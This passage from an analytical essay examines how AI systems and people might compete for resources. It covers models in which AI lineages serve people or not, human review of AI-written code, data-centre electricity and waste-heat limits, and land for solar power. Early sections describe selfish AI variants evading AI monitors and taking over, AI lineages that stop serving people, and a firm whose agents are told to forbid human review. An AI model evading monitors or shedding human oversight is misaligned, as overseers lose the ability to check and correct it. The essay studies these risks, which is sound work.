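Customers also pay AI companies in ordinary times. Lo and Zhao show that if these rewards favour helpful copies by enough to make up for what they give up by helping, every copy in the winning lineage serves people. This is closer to how the industry works now, and it is the best argument for Butler's view. But it requires payments to depend on what benefits people, and people often pay for things that are bad for them.

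### When human help is spread too thin

Human help can also run short because AI multiplies. Suppose engineers can restore only a fixed number of copies, and a lineage's own capacity is now 1 per cent of what people can do for each copy. If the AI population grows twentyfold, human help per copy falls to a twentieth and the ratio rises to 20 per cent. That nearly reaches the threshold, even though neither AI's ability to repair itself nor people's ability to judge it has changed. Lo and Zhao prove that if lineages can keep growing without human help, service to people eventually disappears for good. If they can't, failures keep reducing their numbers, and some service can return.

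People may also stop judging AI systems carefully, because the burden of checking falls on those who do it while everyone shares the benefit. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among humans, which would take generations. Companies have a similar incentive to skip the checks because doing so saves money, and they can act on it within a single quarter.

Some service to people may not be enough to keep them alive. In the model, copies that serve people raise human population growth and the others lower it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to that influence, people survive in the long run only if:

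f > harm/(benefit + harm)

If a copy that serves people does twice as much good as another copy does harm, at least a third of copies must serve them. With perfect targeting and self-restoration at 5 per cent of human capacity, the table puts the share at only 15 per cent, so people's numbers would fall towards zero even though AI still gave them some help. A lineage that couldn't restore itself would collapse before that happened, because fewer people would be left to repair it as their numbers fell.

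The outcome can also depend on luck. In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao let human repair capacity grow with the human population. One run had five shared failures in the first human generation, which held AI back long enough for people to multiply and for service to become worthwhile. Another run began identically but had only one failure, so AI multiplied too soon and people declined. People came out ahead in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

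Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of assumptions. With no self-restoration and no rewards in normal times, 2.4 per cent produced enough service for human survival. Adding rewards worth 20 per cent of a copy's normal output raised this to 36 per cent. These percentages are shares of the assumed ranges, not probabilities. Nobody has a record of failures severe enough to wipe out every copy that isn't restored, so p is close to a guess.

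The assumption I would trust least, a reader might reasonably say, is that copies in a lineage act independently.

Twenty per cent of them serve people while the rest replicate, and this mixture is the insurance. But copies of one model tend to behave alike. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider lineages whose copies all do the same thing in each cycle. The winning lineage then either always serves people or never does. With the figures above and perfect targeting, the threshold for self-restoration falls from 20 per cent of human capacity to about 0.6 per cent.

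Selection in the model can also be slow. In three simulated cases, a lineage mix that started out helpful under human control took 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to approach its long-run level after control ended. Developers would redesign their systems many times in that period, and capable systems might deliberately change their own behaviour. Lo and Zhao also assume the harm to people without deriving it from a shortage of land, energy or anything else. Their model can therefore be used to work out when AI would have a reason to help people, but not which resource the two would contest.

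### Bidding for people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering bargaining. Suppose an indifferent AI could produce 70 per cent of its output without people. It would then give up at most 30 per cent of the available resources to keep their cooperation. Competition among AIs for human partners could raise the human share to that limit, but not above it. If people need 20 per cent to live as well as they did before AI, 30 per cent is enough. Once AI can produce 90 per cent of its output alone, it will offer at most 10 per cent, which is too little however much the AIs compete.

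People compete with one another too. Mohseni shows that if several human groups can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A firm that controls an essential chip-making machine could bargain well with AI, but one of a billion interchangeable users could not.

Mohseni also considers AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. If helpful variants leave people 20 per cent of the resources, selfish ones spread unless they expect to lose at least that much in penalties. Monitors that catch half of the selfish variants and take 30 per cent of their resources impose an expected loss of only 15 per cent. When the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as the selfish variants spread, and past a certain point the selfish variants take over.

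### Attention as a resource

In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that information consumes its recipients' attention, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Eight billion people awake for 16 hours a day have 128 billion hours of attention a day. AI can produce more for them to look at, but it can't increase the number of hours in a day.

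So far, AI assistants take up little of that time. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 per cent two years earlier. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August. Nield's *Rise of the AI refuseniks* (2026) describes a survey in which heavy daily use fell over the past year, though the publisher Future ran the survey itself. OpenAI says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in reporting a low figure, but even double that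 average would be far below the 4.8 hours a day that Gallup found American teenagers spending on social media in 2023.

Most of this use seems closer to looking things up than to seeking company. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American adults volunteered, health was the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten. Time spent on companionship is harder to measure. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month.

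AI-made material also competes with human work for an audience. Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, reports that 60 per cent of American adults read the AI summaries above Google's search results. Pew tracked people's browsing in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches that showed a summary and 15 per cent of those that didn't. Some of that gap may reflect simpler questions, but it is large enough to worry anyone whose income depends on website visits. In music, the streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-made, yet they drew only around half a per cent of streams. Deezer judged most of those streams fraudulent, with software posing as listeners to collect royalties, so AI can take income meant for musicians without attracting any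 human listeners.

Attention is also a poor substitute for the careful targeting in Lo and Zhao's model. Only 16 per cent of Americans think AI will benefit society, according to a TechSpot headline, and McClain (2026) finds in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults are the most likely to expect harm. Yet use has kept growing. If lineages multiply according to how much people use them, public disapproval has little influence on the process.

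### Reviewers' time

The clearest shortage of human attention is in software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a firm that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

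| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39 = 1.67), roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment. This closely resembles the dilution in Lo and Zhao's model, with a nearly fixed amount of human judgement spread over a growing quantity of AI output.

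Other firms report the same pressure. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, a software company, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests but took 91 per cent longer to review them. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if people can't keep up with Claude. They propose that independent auditors ask researchers to explain their own projects without AI help, and stop work that none of the people responsible can explain.

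Reviewers' time is a limiting resource for AI at these companies, in the sense that more of it would speed growth. But unlike phosphate for algae, it is limiting only because someone requires human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise as human review decreased. That is reassuring about the code, although counting reversals misses many problems that emerge slowly. It also gives companies a reason to drop the requirement, and those that keep it may fall behind.

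### If AI no longer needed an audience

AI systems currently need people's attention for instructions, feedback, training data, purchases and approval. Each minute of attention already supports more computing than it used to, because one request can now set an agent working for hours. Bodkin and colleagues describe a stage that Anthropic is working towards, in which Claude starts most agents itself and people step in only when something goes wrong. If AI systems eventually traded mainly with each other, human attention would be worth almost nothing to them, so they would stop competing for it and its scarcity would no longer limit their growth. In the two-population example, this change returns α₂₂ to 0.01.

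People need one another's attention for friendship, care and bringing up children. AI competes for that attention now when a company earns money by keeping someone talking to a chatbot. A system with nothing to gain from human company would have no reason to compete for it, and people might have more time for each other. But those who had come to rely on AI for companionship or medical advice could suddenly lose access to it.

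Writers, musicians and other creators depend on people's attention for their income. They might win back some of their audience if AI companies stopped trying to attract it, though people could still run old models and would still have everything those models had made. Their audience might also have little money to pay them if AI had replaced most paid work.

Mohseni accepts that an AI with no need for people might leave them alone, as long as it can get what it wants without taking anything they have. But an AI that had lost all interest in human attention would still need electricity, which people also use.

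## Energy and waste heat

People and AI systems already draw electricity from the same grids. Data centres use a small part of the world's energy, and for now their effect on other customers depends mostly on how fast companies can build power plants and lines. An AI industry that kept growing on Earth would eventually be limited by how fast the planet can shed heat.

### What data centres use now

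The standard estimates come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, and will use about 950 TWh in 2030.

Only part of this is for AI. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, while Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, shows conventional ones growing by 40 per cent. If A is what the AI-focused sites used in 2025, those rates and the two totals give:

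3A + 1.4(485 − A) = 950

A = 169

| | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | about 170 TWh | about 510 TWh |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| World electricity use | 28,600 TWh | 33,600 TWh |
| Data centres' share of the world total | 1.7 per cent | 2.8 per cent |

The split is approximate, because the growth rates are rounded and conventional sites also run some AI. The world totals come from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) and Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Electricity is only part of the energy people use. The total is 633 exajoules a year, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), and 485 TWh is 1.75 exajoules, or about 0.3 per cent of that.

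Data centres' share of electricity use varies widely between countries. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. In Ireland they use more than a fifth. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American electricity use will grow by more than 420 TWh over five years, with data centres among the main causes.

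Worldwide, electricity generation is growing by much more each year than data centres' demand for it. Solar output alone is rising by about 600 TWh a year, according to the IEA, which is more than all data centres use and over eight times the growth in their use in 2025. In the first half of 2026, wholesale prices in South Australia and California fell below zero in about a fifth of all hours because the grid had more power than it could use. Electricity is often short in particular places at particular times, but the world as a whole isn't running out of it.

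### Household bills on the largest American grid

The best evidence that data centres raise other people's bills comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM's customers pay power plants for electricity and also for capacity, which is a promise to be available when demand peaks. PJM normally buys capacity at auction three years ahead. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, gives the daily price of a megawatt of capacity as $28.92 for 2024/25 and $269.92 for 2025/26. The latest auction, for 2028/29, ended at $325 even with a price cap.

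PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates what these auctions would have cost if the demand forecast had excluded data centres. It attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Some of that money pays for capacity to serve data centres that have not been built yet.

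The amounts are so large because every plant in the auction receives the same price. Suppose that 150,000 megawatts would cost $100 each per day, and that adding 5,000 for data centres raises the price to $300. The daily cost rises from $15 million to $46.5 million. The data centres pay $1.5 million of that, and customers who use no more than before pay the other $45 million.

Capacity is still only one part of a bill. The table breaks down the average cost of a megawatt-hour on PJM's wholesale market, calculated from the totals and percentages in Monitoring Analytics (2026).

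| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49 | $73 | 61 per cent |
| Capacity | $6 | $20 | 34 per cent |
| Transmission | $19 | $20 | 3 per cent |
| Other | $2 | $2 | 2 per cent |
| Total | $76 | $115 | |

Utility Dive (2026), citing the monitor's figures, reports that data centres accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 per cent, of wholesale cost from January to July through capacity charges. For a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, that is about $105 if the supplier spreads the cost evenly. The 9 per cent excludes energy and transmission costs, which the monitor thinks data centres have also raised. Most of the 2026 increase was in energy, which also responds to weather and fuel prices, so it would be wrong to blame data centres for the whole rise.

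PJM replied that prices were working correctly and reflected real supply and demand, according to Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid*. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, mainly blame PJM itself. They rebuilt its main planning model and estimate that errors in it will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data to the industry, but its claim is compatible with the monitor's. When supply is a few gigawatts short, the price would fall if a few gigawatts of data centres were removed or if PJM found a few gigawatts of supply that a faulty model had overlooked. The two estimates measure different things, so they can't be added together or subtracted from each other.

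Outside PJM, more demand has often gone with stable or falling prices. Kauf compares changes in real prices and demand between 2019 and 2024 across American states, the European Union and parts of Asia, and finds that growth in demand doesn't necessarily raise prices. A grid has large fixed costs. If it costs $100 million a year and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour has to bring in 10 cents. If new data centres use another quarter of a billion, the amount needed per kilowatt-hour falls to 8 cents if the grid needs no new equipment, but rises to 11.2 cents if it needs $40 million a year of new equipment. Data centres tend to require new equipment because they are large, sit close together and arrive quickly, but they can make electricity cheaper for everyone where a grid has spare capacity. Average American wholesale prices in the second quarter of 2026 were close to those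 of a year earlier, so PJM is not typical even of the United States.

### Shortages that construction can end

Prices like PJM's would normally bring in new power plants, but so far they have brought in too few. For 2027/28, PJM secured a reserve of 14.4 per cent above expected peak demand, short of its 20 per cent target. It blamed the surge in data centres and delays in equipment supply. Lahvis and colleagues add that developers struggle to get permits and sites. Each auction also guarantees a price for just one year, while a plant takes decades to pay for itself, and developers can't be sure that the forecast data centres will be built.

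Kauf lists the energy bottlenecks as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines, with delays measured in years. Some data-centre companies are building their own gas plants to avoid the wait, and the IEA expects these to supply between 15 and 27 gigawatts by 2030. A site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand, so it needs extra turbines. Companies that build their own plants still compete with other buyers for gas turbines, orders for which rose by 70 per cent in 2025.

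Whoever gets a grid connection first keeps it. But companies can build more connections and more turbine factories, so shortages of both connections and turbines should ease if demand stops accelerating. That may not happen soon. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that the grid operator PJM says data-centre demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038, on a grid whose peak this year is about 156 gigawatts.

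One remedy would divide the supply between data centres and other customers. Joseph Bowring, who runs Monitoring Analytics, wants data centres to contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then stop paying for the effect of data centres on the main auction. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November Monitoring Analytics and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. In ecological terms, dividing the supply would be partitioning by rule, and it would work only as long as somebody enforced the rule.

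Humans and AI could also partition electricity by time, with data centres using more when prices fall below zero and less on hot evenings. But computing equipment costs far more than the power it uses. Equipment that draws one megawatt costs about $50 million and lasts five years, which is $10 million a year, while running it all year takes 8,760 megawatt-hours, or $0.7 million at $80 each. Owners therefore lose much more by leaving chips idle than they save on electricity, though batteries can help them keep the chips running when power is expensive.

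On the same figures, households would struggle to outbid data centres for electricity. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running the data centre by less than 7 per cent, but many families would have to cut back long before the price doubled.

Fuel shortages already fall hardest on the buyers least able to pay. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the conflict in the Middle East cut off nearly a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas in 2026, in what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history. Wholesale electricity prices rose by more than 30 per cent in Japan and the European Union, but both kept buying. Bangladesh and Pakistan were less able to pay and had to use less. AI didn't cause that shortage, but five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas, so they would be among the buyers best able to pay in a future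 one.

### Why efficiency has not reduced demand

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain from better algorithms at about sixfold a year. These figures measure somewhat different things, but both are far higher than the growth in electricity use at AI-focused sites, which was 50 per cent in 2025.

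If total energy use rose by half while each task took a tenth as much energy, the amount of work must have grown about fifteenfold (1.5 × 10). Major AI companies reported that their active users roughly tripled over the past year, so work per user grew about fivefold. If efficiency improved only sixfold, total work grew about ninefold and work per user about threefold.

Much of the extra work was more demanding. Answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use. But making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. Kauf notes that today's data centres have enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. If AI only wrote for human readers, their limited time would already have capped its demand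 for power, but that cap doesn't apply to agents that work for hours on one request or for other agents.

Efficiency can also make AI a stronger competitor for electricity. Suppose a kilowatt-hour first powers ten tasks that sell for 5 cents each, and a year later powers a hundred that sell for 1 cent each. The data centre then earns $1 from that kilowatt-hour instead of 50 cents, so it can afford to pay more for it. If the price of a task had fallen to a fifth of a cent, the data centre would earn only 20 cents and could afford less. In Tilman's terms, greater efficiency lowers AI's R*. Efficient AI would leave more electricity for people only if its owners ran out of profitable things for it to do.

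AI might instead help people to use less energy. The IEA estimates that known applications could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. It expects data centres to use 950 TWh (3.4 exajoules) in 2030, so the savings could easily exceed data centres' energy use for some time. Faster economic growth from AI would counteract these savings by adding 1 to 4 per cent to world energy demand in 2035. In the long run, people can't save more than the 633 exajoules they now use. If data centres' energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, it would reach that amount in 39 years.

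### How much heat Earth can shed

Like a satellite, Earth can get rid of the heat that machines give off only by radiating it to space. Of the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach it, Earth reflects 30 per cent and absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Human energy use, averaged over the year, is:

633 × 10¹⁸ joules / 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds = 2.0 × 10¹³ watts

One per cent of the absorbed sunlight is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 60 times what people use now. An industry that released this much new heat would force Earth to warm until it radiated 1 per cent more. Earth radiates to space like an object at about 255 kelvin (−18°C), which is colder than its surface because much of the radiation leaves from high in the atmosphere. By the fourth-power rule for radiation, the warming needed is:

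255 × (1.01^¼ − 1) = 0.6 kelvin

The surface would warm by roughly as much before feedbacks. Warmer air then holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. These feedbacks would probably more than double the warming. Spread over the planet, the extra heat comes to about 2.4 watts per square metre, a little less than the net warming effect of everything people have added to the atmosphere so far. Present energy use gives off only about 0.04 watts per square metre, so waste heat has little effect on the climate today except in city centres.

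If energy use grows continuously at a rate r, it reaches 60 times its present level after ln(60)/r years.

| New heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Warming before feedbacks | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 60 | 0.6 K | 205 | 27 |
| 10 per cent | 600 | 6 K | 320 | 43 |
| 100 per cent | 6,000 | 48 K | 435 | 58 |

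World energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the 1960s. At that rate, waste heat would take many generations to make the climate uncomfortable. At 15 per cent a year, it would do so within a few decades, and only 15 years later the climate would devastate harvests.

Growth at 15 per cent has a recent precedent, since data centres grew slightly faster than that in 2025. They started from a very low base, which leaves more time before their growth reaches limits on energy or waste heat.

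| What grows | Power used now | Growth a year | Years until it equals 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human energy use | 20 terawatts | 15 per cent | 27 |
| All data centres | 0.055 terawatts | 15 per cent | 67 |
| AI-focused data centres, tripling every five years | 0.019 terawatts | 22 per cent | 50 |

The last two rows count only the electricity that reaches the data centre. If it came from plants that turn a third of their heat into electricity, the total heat would triple, and the limit for all data centres would arrive about seven years sooner. A one-off tenfold gain in efficiency would delay the limit by 15 years at 15 per cent growth. These rows illustrate, rather than forecast, how soon a growth rate that seems ordinary in one industry would matter to the whole planet if an autonomous industry could keep it up.

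Heat would harm people long before it stopped machines. Someone in humid air above about 35°C can't cool down by sweating, and most crops fail in conditions that computers can tolerate. Hotter air would make cooling more expensive for an AI industry on the ground, but the industry could keep growing long after farming became impossible in much of the world. Waste heat would then limit the human population much as the alcohol produced by yeasts limited their growth in Gause's experiments.

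Warming also increases people's need for electricity. Evans reports that the IEA expects world demand for cooling to overtake demand for heating this year and to account for 40 per cent of the growth in useful energy over the next decade. In Tilman's terms, a hotter planet raises the human R* for electricity, so people would need more of it while AI was also using more.

Zhu and Zhu argue that the limit may come much earlier than a calculation that assumes gradual change suggests, because a stressed climate can shift abruptly once it passes a threshold. That is possible, but they don't estimate where the threshold lies, and greenhouse gases could push the climate past one even without waste heat.

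### Which sources add heat

The calculation so far assumes that all the heat is new. Coal, oil, gas and uranium hold energy that would otherwise have stayed underground, and a fusion reactor would release energy from hydrogen that would otherwise have stayed in the sea. Sunlight arrives whether or not anyone uses it, so Zhu and Zhu treat solar and wind power as safe because they redirect heat that is already flowing. A solar panel sends part of the energy it absorbs to a data centre as electricity, which becomes heat there instead of in the ground beneath the panel.

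This is only mostly true, because panels are darker than some of the ground they cover. A panel that reflects 10 per cent of the light and converts 20 per cent into electricity absorbs extra heat, for each watt of electricity, of:

(share the ground reflects − 0.10) / 0.20

| Source of one watt of electricity | New heat |
|---|---|
| Coal, fission or fusion plant that converts a third of its heat | 3 watts |
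| Efficient gas plant | 1.7 watts |
| Solar panel on pale desert that reflects 35 per cent | up to 1.25 watts |
| Solar panel on grassland that reflects 20 per cent | up to 0.5 watts |
| Solar panel on dark ground that reflects 10 per cent | about 0 |

The solar figures are upper limits, because the atmosphere would have absorbed some of the reflected light anyway. Solar power in the pale deserts that suit it best could add a surprising amount of heat, though less than half as much as a fusion plant that boils water to drive a turbine. More efficient panels would reduce this heat. Solar power beamed down from orbit would add at least a watt of heat for every watt used.

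Coal, oil and gas would run into climate and supply limits before they reached the waste heat limit. Their carbon dioxide warms the planet far more than the heat of burning them does. Nachtrieb and Smith count about 644,000 exajoules in the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium, which would last about a thousand years at present rates but only 17 years at 60 times present use. The deuterium in seawater, a hydrogen isotope that a fusion industry could burn, holds 15.8 trillion exajoules, enough for about 400 million years at that higher rate. The heat limit therefore matters mainly if someone makes fusion work cheaply or builds reactors that get far more energy out of uranium. Otherwise, a very large AI industry would have to depend on sunlight, and would run short of sunlit surface before it overheated the planet.

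### A more dramatic estimate

Nachtrieb and Smith consider a far worse outcome, the "Kelvin Limit", at which waste heat raises Earth's surface to 100°C. They calculate that growth of 15 per cent a year would reach it in 67 years. Coincidentally, data centres alone would take the same time to add 1 per cent. The arithmetic is sound, but three choices behind it affect how the result should be interpreted.

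The paper understates the danger by using the boiling of the oceans as its limit. On the paper's assumptions, a 1 per cent addition would come after 27 years, and people would be in serious trouble for decades before the oceans boiled.

Their calculation also applies the 15 per cent growth rate, which comes from data centres, to all 633 exajoules of human energy use from the first year. It treats data-centre growth as AI growth, although AI-focused sites use only about a third of data-centre power. If data centres grew at 15 per cent from their actual size, they would reach the same limit after about 106 years. The starting temperature matters least. Their result implies 255 kelvin, although the surface averages about 288, and starting from 288 shortens the time to the limit from 67 years to 62.

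In a separate simulation, AI's electricity demand grows at 15 per cent a year and all other demand at 2 per cent. The researchers expect the two to be equal by about 2050, but these rates and AI's 1.5 per cent share in 2024 give a date in the later 2050s. In the same simulation, fusion expands until the deuterium runs out in 2200, decades after the planet would have boiled.

Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper presents solar collection in space as the obvious next step. His affiliation doesn't make the figures wrong, but another response to a heat limit is to stop growing on Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith also list several things that might slow AI first, including expensive electricity and a shortage of training data. Their most useful result is that the size of a resource matters little under steady growth. At 15 per cent a year, demand equal to all the sunlight reaching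 Earth would grow to match the Sun's entire output in about 143 years, even though the Sun gives off more than two billion times as much.

### Food, fuel and electricity

Food and electricity share other inputs besides sunlight. Factories make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, which also fuels the turbines that data centres are ordering. About half the world's people depend on food grown with this fertiliser. Farms also use diesel for tractors and electricity for pumps and cold stores. A shortage of any of these inputs can therefore make food more expensive, even though AI systems consume no food.

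Some of these inputs can replace others. A factory can make fertiliser with hydrogen split from water by electricity, so a country with plenty of solar power needs less natural gas for its farms. Electric lamps can also replace sunlight for growing staple food, but much less efficiently. If lamps and plants together turned about 2 per cent of the electricity into food energy, feeding one person, whose body runs on 100 watts, would take 5,000 watts of electricity. For eight billion people this comes to 40 terawatts, twice as much as all the energy people use now.

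Nobody today could replace the sunlight on the world's farms with artificial light. An Earth-bound AI industry at the 1 per cent heat limit would have 1,200 terawatts, and could feed everyone indoors with about 3 per cent of it. Abundant energy could therefore keep people alive even after fields had failed, as long as whoever controlled the energy chose to use it for them.

### How far energy needs overlap

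People and AI systems use the same electricity, but today they compete for it mainly on crowded grids, where it is a limiting resource for AI companies and poorer households. More power plants and connections would help both, and the shortage isn't a lasting physical limit. On most of the world's grids, AI still accounts for a small share of demand.

Humans and AI would compete for resources much more if AI industry expanded on Earth. Even if machines and people used different fuels, their waste heat would leave through the same atmosphere. Switching to solar power would shift much of the competition from heat to sunlit land. An AI industry growing at 2 per cent a year would leave centuries to agree on how to share heat capacity and land, while one growing at 15 per cent might leave a few decades. People tolerate less heat than machines, so rising temperatures would harm them before slowing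 a largely autonomous industry.

With expansion into space, most of AI's energy use would no longer compete with people's for fuel, grids or the atmosphere's capacity to lose heat. People and AI would still share the sunlight on its way to Earth and any power that industry in space sent back to the surface.

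## Land and cooling water

An AI industry powered by sunlight would need land to collect it. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (Korecki and Carissimo, 2026) compares data centres to organisms that compete with plants for space, water and sunlight, and with people for water and energy. The paper offers this as an analogy and gives no quantities. The competition for land could become very large. The competition for water is mostly local, and machines can avoid it much more easily than people can.

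### The buildings and their power supply

Data centres themselves take up little room. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has space for 1.2 gigawatts on roughly 400 hectares. At that density, all the world's data centres, which draw 55 gigawatts on average, would fit into a square about 14 kilometres across, whereas farmers cultivate about 16 million square kilometres.

New data centres are larger than old ones and further from cities. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) reports that most older American data centres draw no more than 1 or 2 megawatts, while new requests for grid connections generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach a gigawatt. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief for the Pacific Institute, a water research group, cites a Pew analysis in which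 87 per cent of existing American data centres are urban but more than two-thirds of planned ones are rural.

Much more land goes to supplying the power. Take a data centre that draws 1 gigawatt all year and gets all of it from solar panels with a capacity factor of 25 per cent, meaning that they produce a quarter of what they would in constant full sun. A solar farm typically needs about 2 hectares per megawatt, including the gaps that stop one row of panels from shading the next:

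1 GW / 0.25 = 4 GW of panels

4,000 MW × 2 hectares = 8,000 hectares

Batteries for the night lose some of the electricity they store, which adds perhaps 600 hectares, and getting through cloudy winter weeks would require still more panels or another source. Smaller estimates often leave out the gaps between panels. *Optimizing Microgrid Composition for Sustainable Data Centers* (2025) allows a plot of 150 by 150 metres for 4 megawatts, roughly the area of the panels alone. At that density, the same data centre would need only 2,250 hectares.

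| Land for 1 gigawatt running all year | Hectares |
|---|---|
| Data centre campus | about 330 |
| Nuclear power station | about 300 |
| Wind farm, turbine bases and roads only | about 900 |
| Wind farm, including the land between turbines | about 100,000 |
| Solar farm | 8,000 |
| Average for data centres' electricity in 2030 | 13,400 |

The last row comes from UNU-INWEH's *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), a report by the United Nations University's water institute. It forecasts a land footprint of 14,500 square kilometres for the 945 TWh that data centres may use in 2030. This is the land used to generate their electricity, though news coverage can give the impression that the data centres themselves will cover it. The average per unit of electricity is higher than the figure for solar power, probably because some sources take far more land than solar panels do. According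 to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), the press release for the report, replacing coal with bioenergy increases the land footprint of electricity about a hundredfold.

The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030. Supplying all 649 TWh from solar farms would take about 590,000 hectares, or 1.5 per cent of the area that American farmers plant with maize. Farmers already use about twenty times as much land as those solar farms would need to grow maize for car ethanol.

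### A hectare of panels and a hectare of maize

In this example, a hectare of solar farm produces 1,095 megawatt-hours a year. The table compares it with a good hectare of American maize, using round figures close to recent US prices.

| | Solar | Maize |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output per hectare | 1,095 MWh | 11.5 tonnes |
| Price | $50 per MWh | $170 per tonne |
| Yearly revenue | $54,750 | $1,955 |
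| Rent to the landowner | about $2,500 | about $600 |
| Rent as a share of revenue | 5 per cent | 31 per cent |

A hectare of solar panels earns 28 times as much revenue as a hectare of maize, but this exaggerates solar's advantage. The panels cost more than half a million dollars, so most of the revenue goes to whoever financed them. A landowner choosing between leases compares the rents, and solar pays about four times as much. To match that, maize would have to earn another $1,900 per hectare each year, or $165 a tonne, which would roughly double its price. People who spend half their income on food would be in serious trouble long before farmland became scarce enough for that to happen.

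A doubling would not necessarily stop the conversion of farmland either, because rent is such a small part of the cost of solar power that developers could pay much more. Raising the price of electricity by $2 per megawatt-hour, or 4 per cent, brings in more per hectare than the whole maize crop. AI companies could bear a larger rise than that, and could outbid any farmer if a lack of suitable land were limiting them. Their computing equipment costs about $10 million a year for each megawatt it draws, and a megawatt takes 8 hectares of solar farm, so they spend about $1.25 million a year on equipment for each hectare of panels that powers it.

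Land is not currently the limiting resource. Companies wait for grid connections, turbines and chips, and the land they need is a small fraction of what is available. Even so, losing one district's fields can mean losing a lot of food. The 8,000 hectares needed for one gigawatt could grow enough maize to meet the food energy needs of about 450,000 people, if people ate it directly instead of feeding it to animals or turning it into fuel.

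### Shared fields, roofs and deserts

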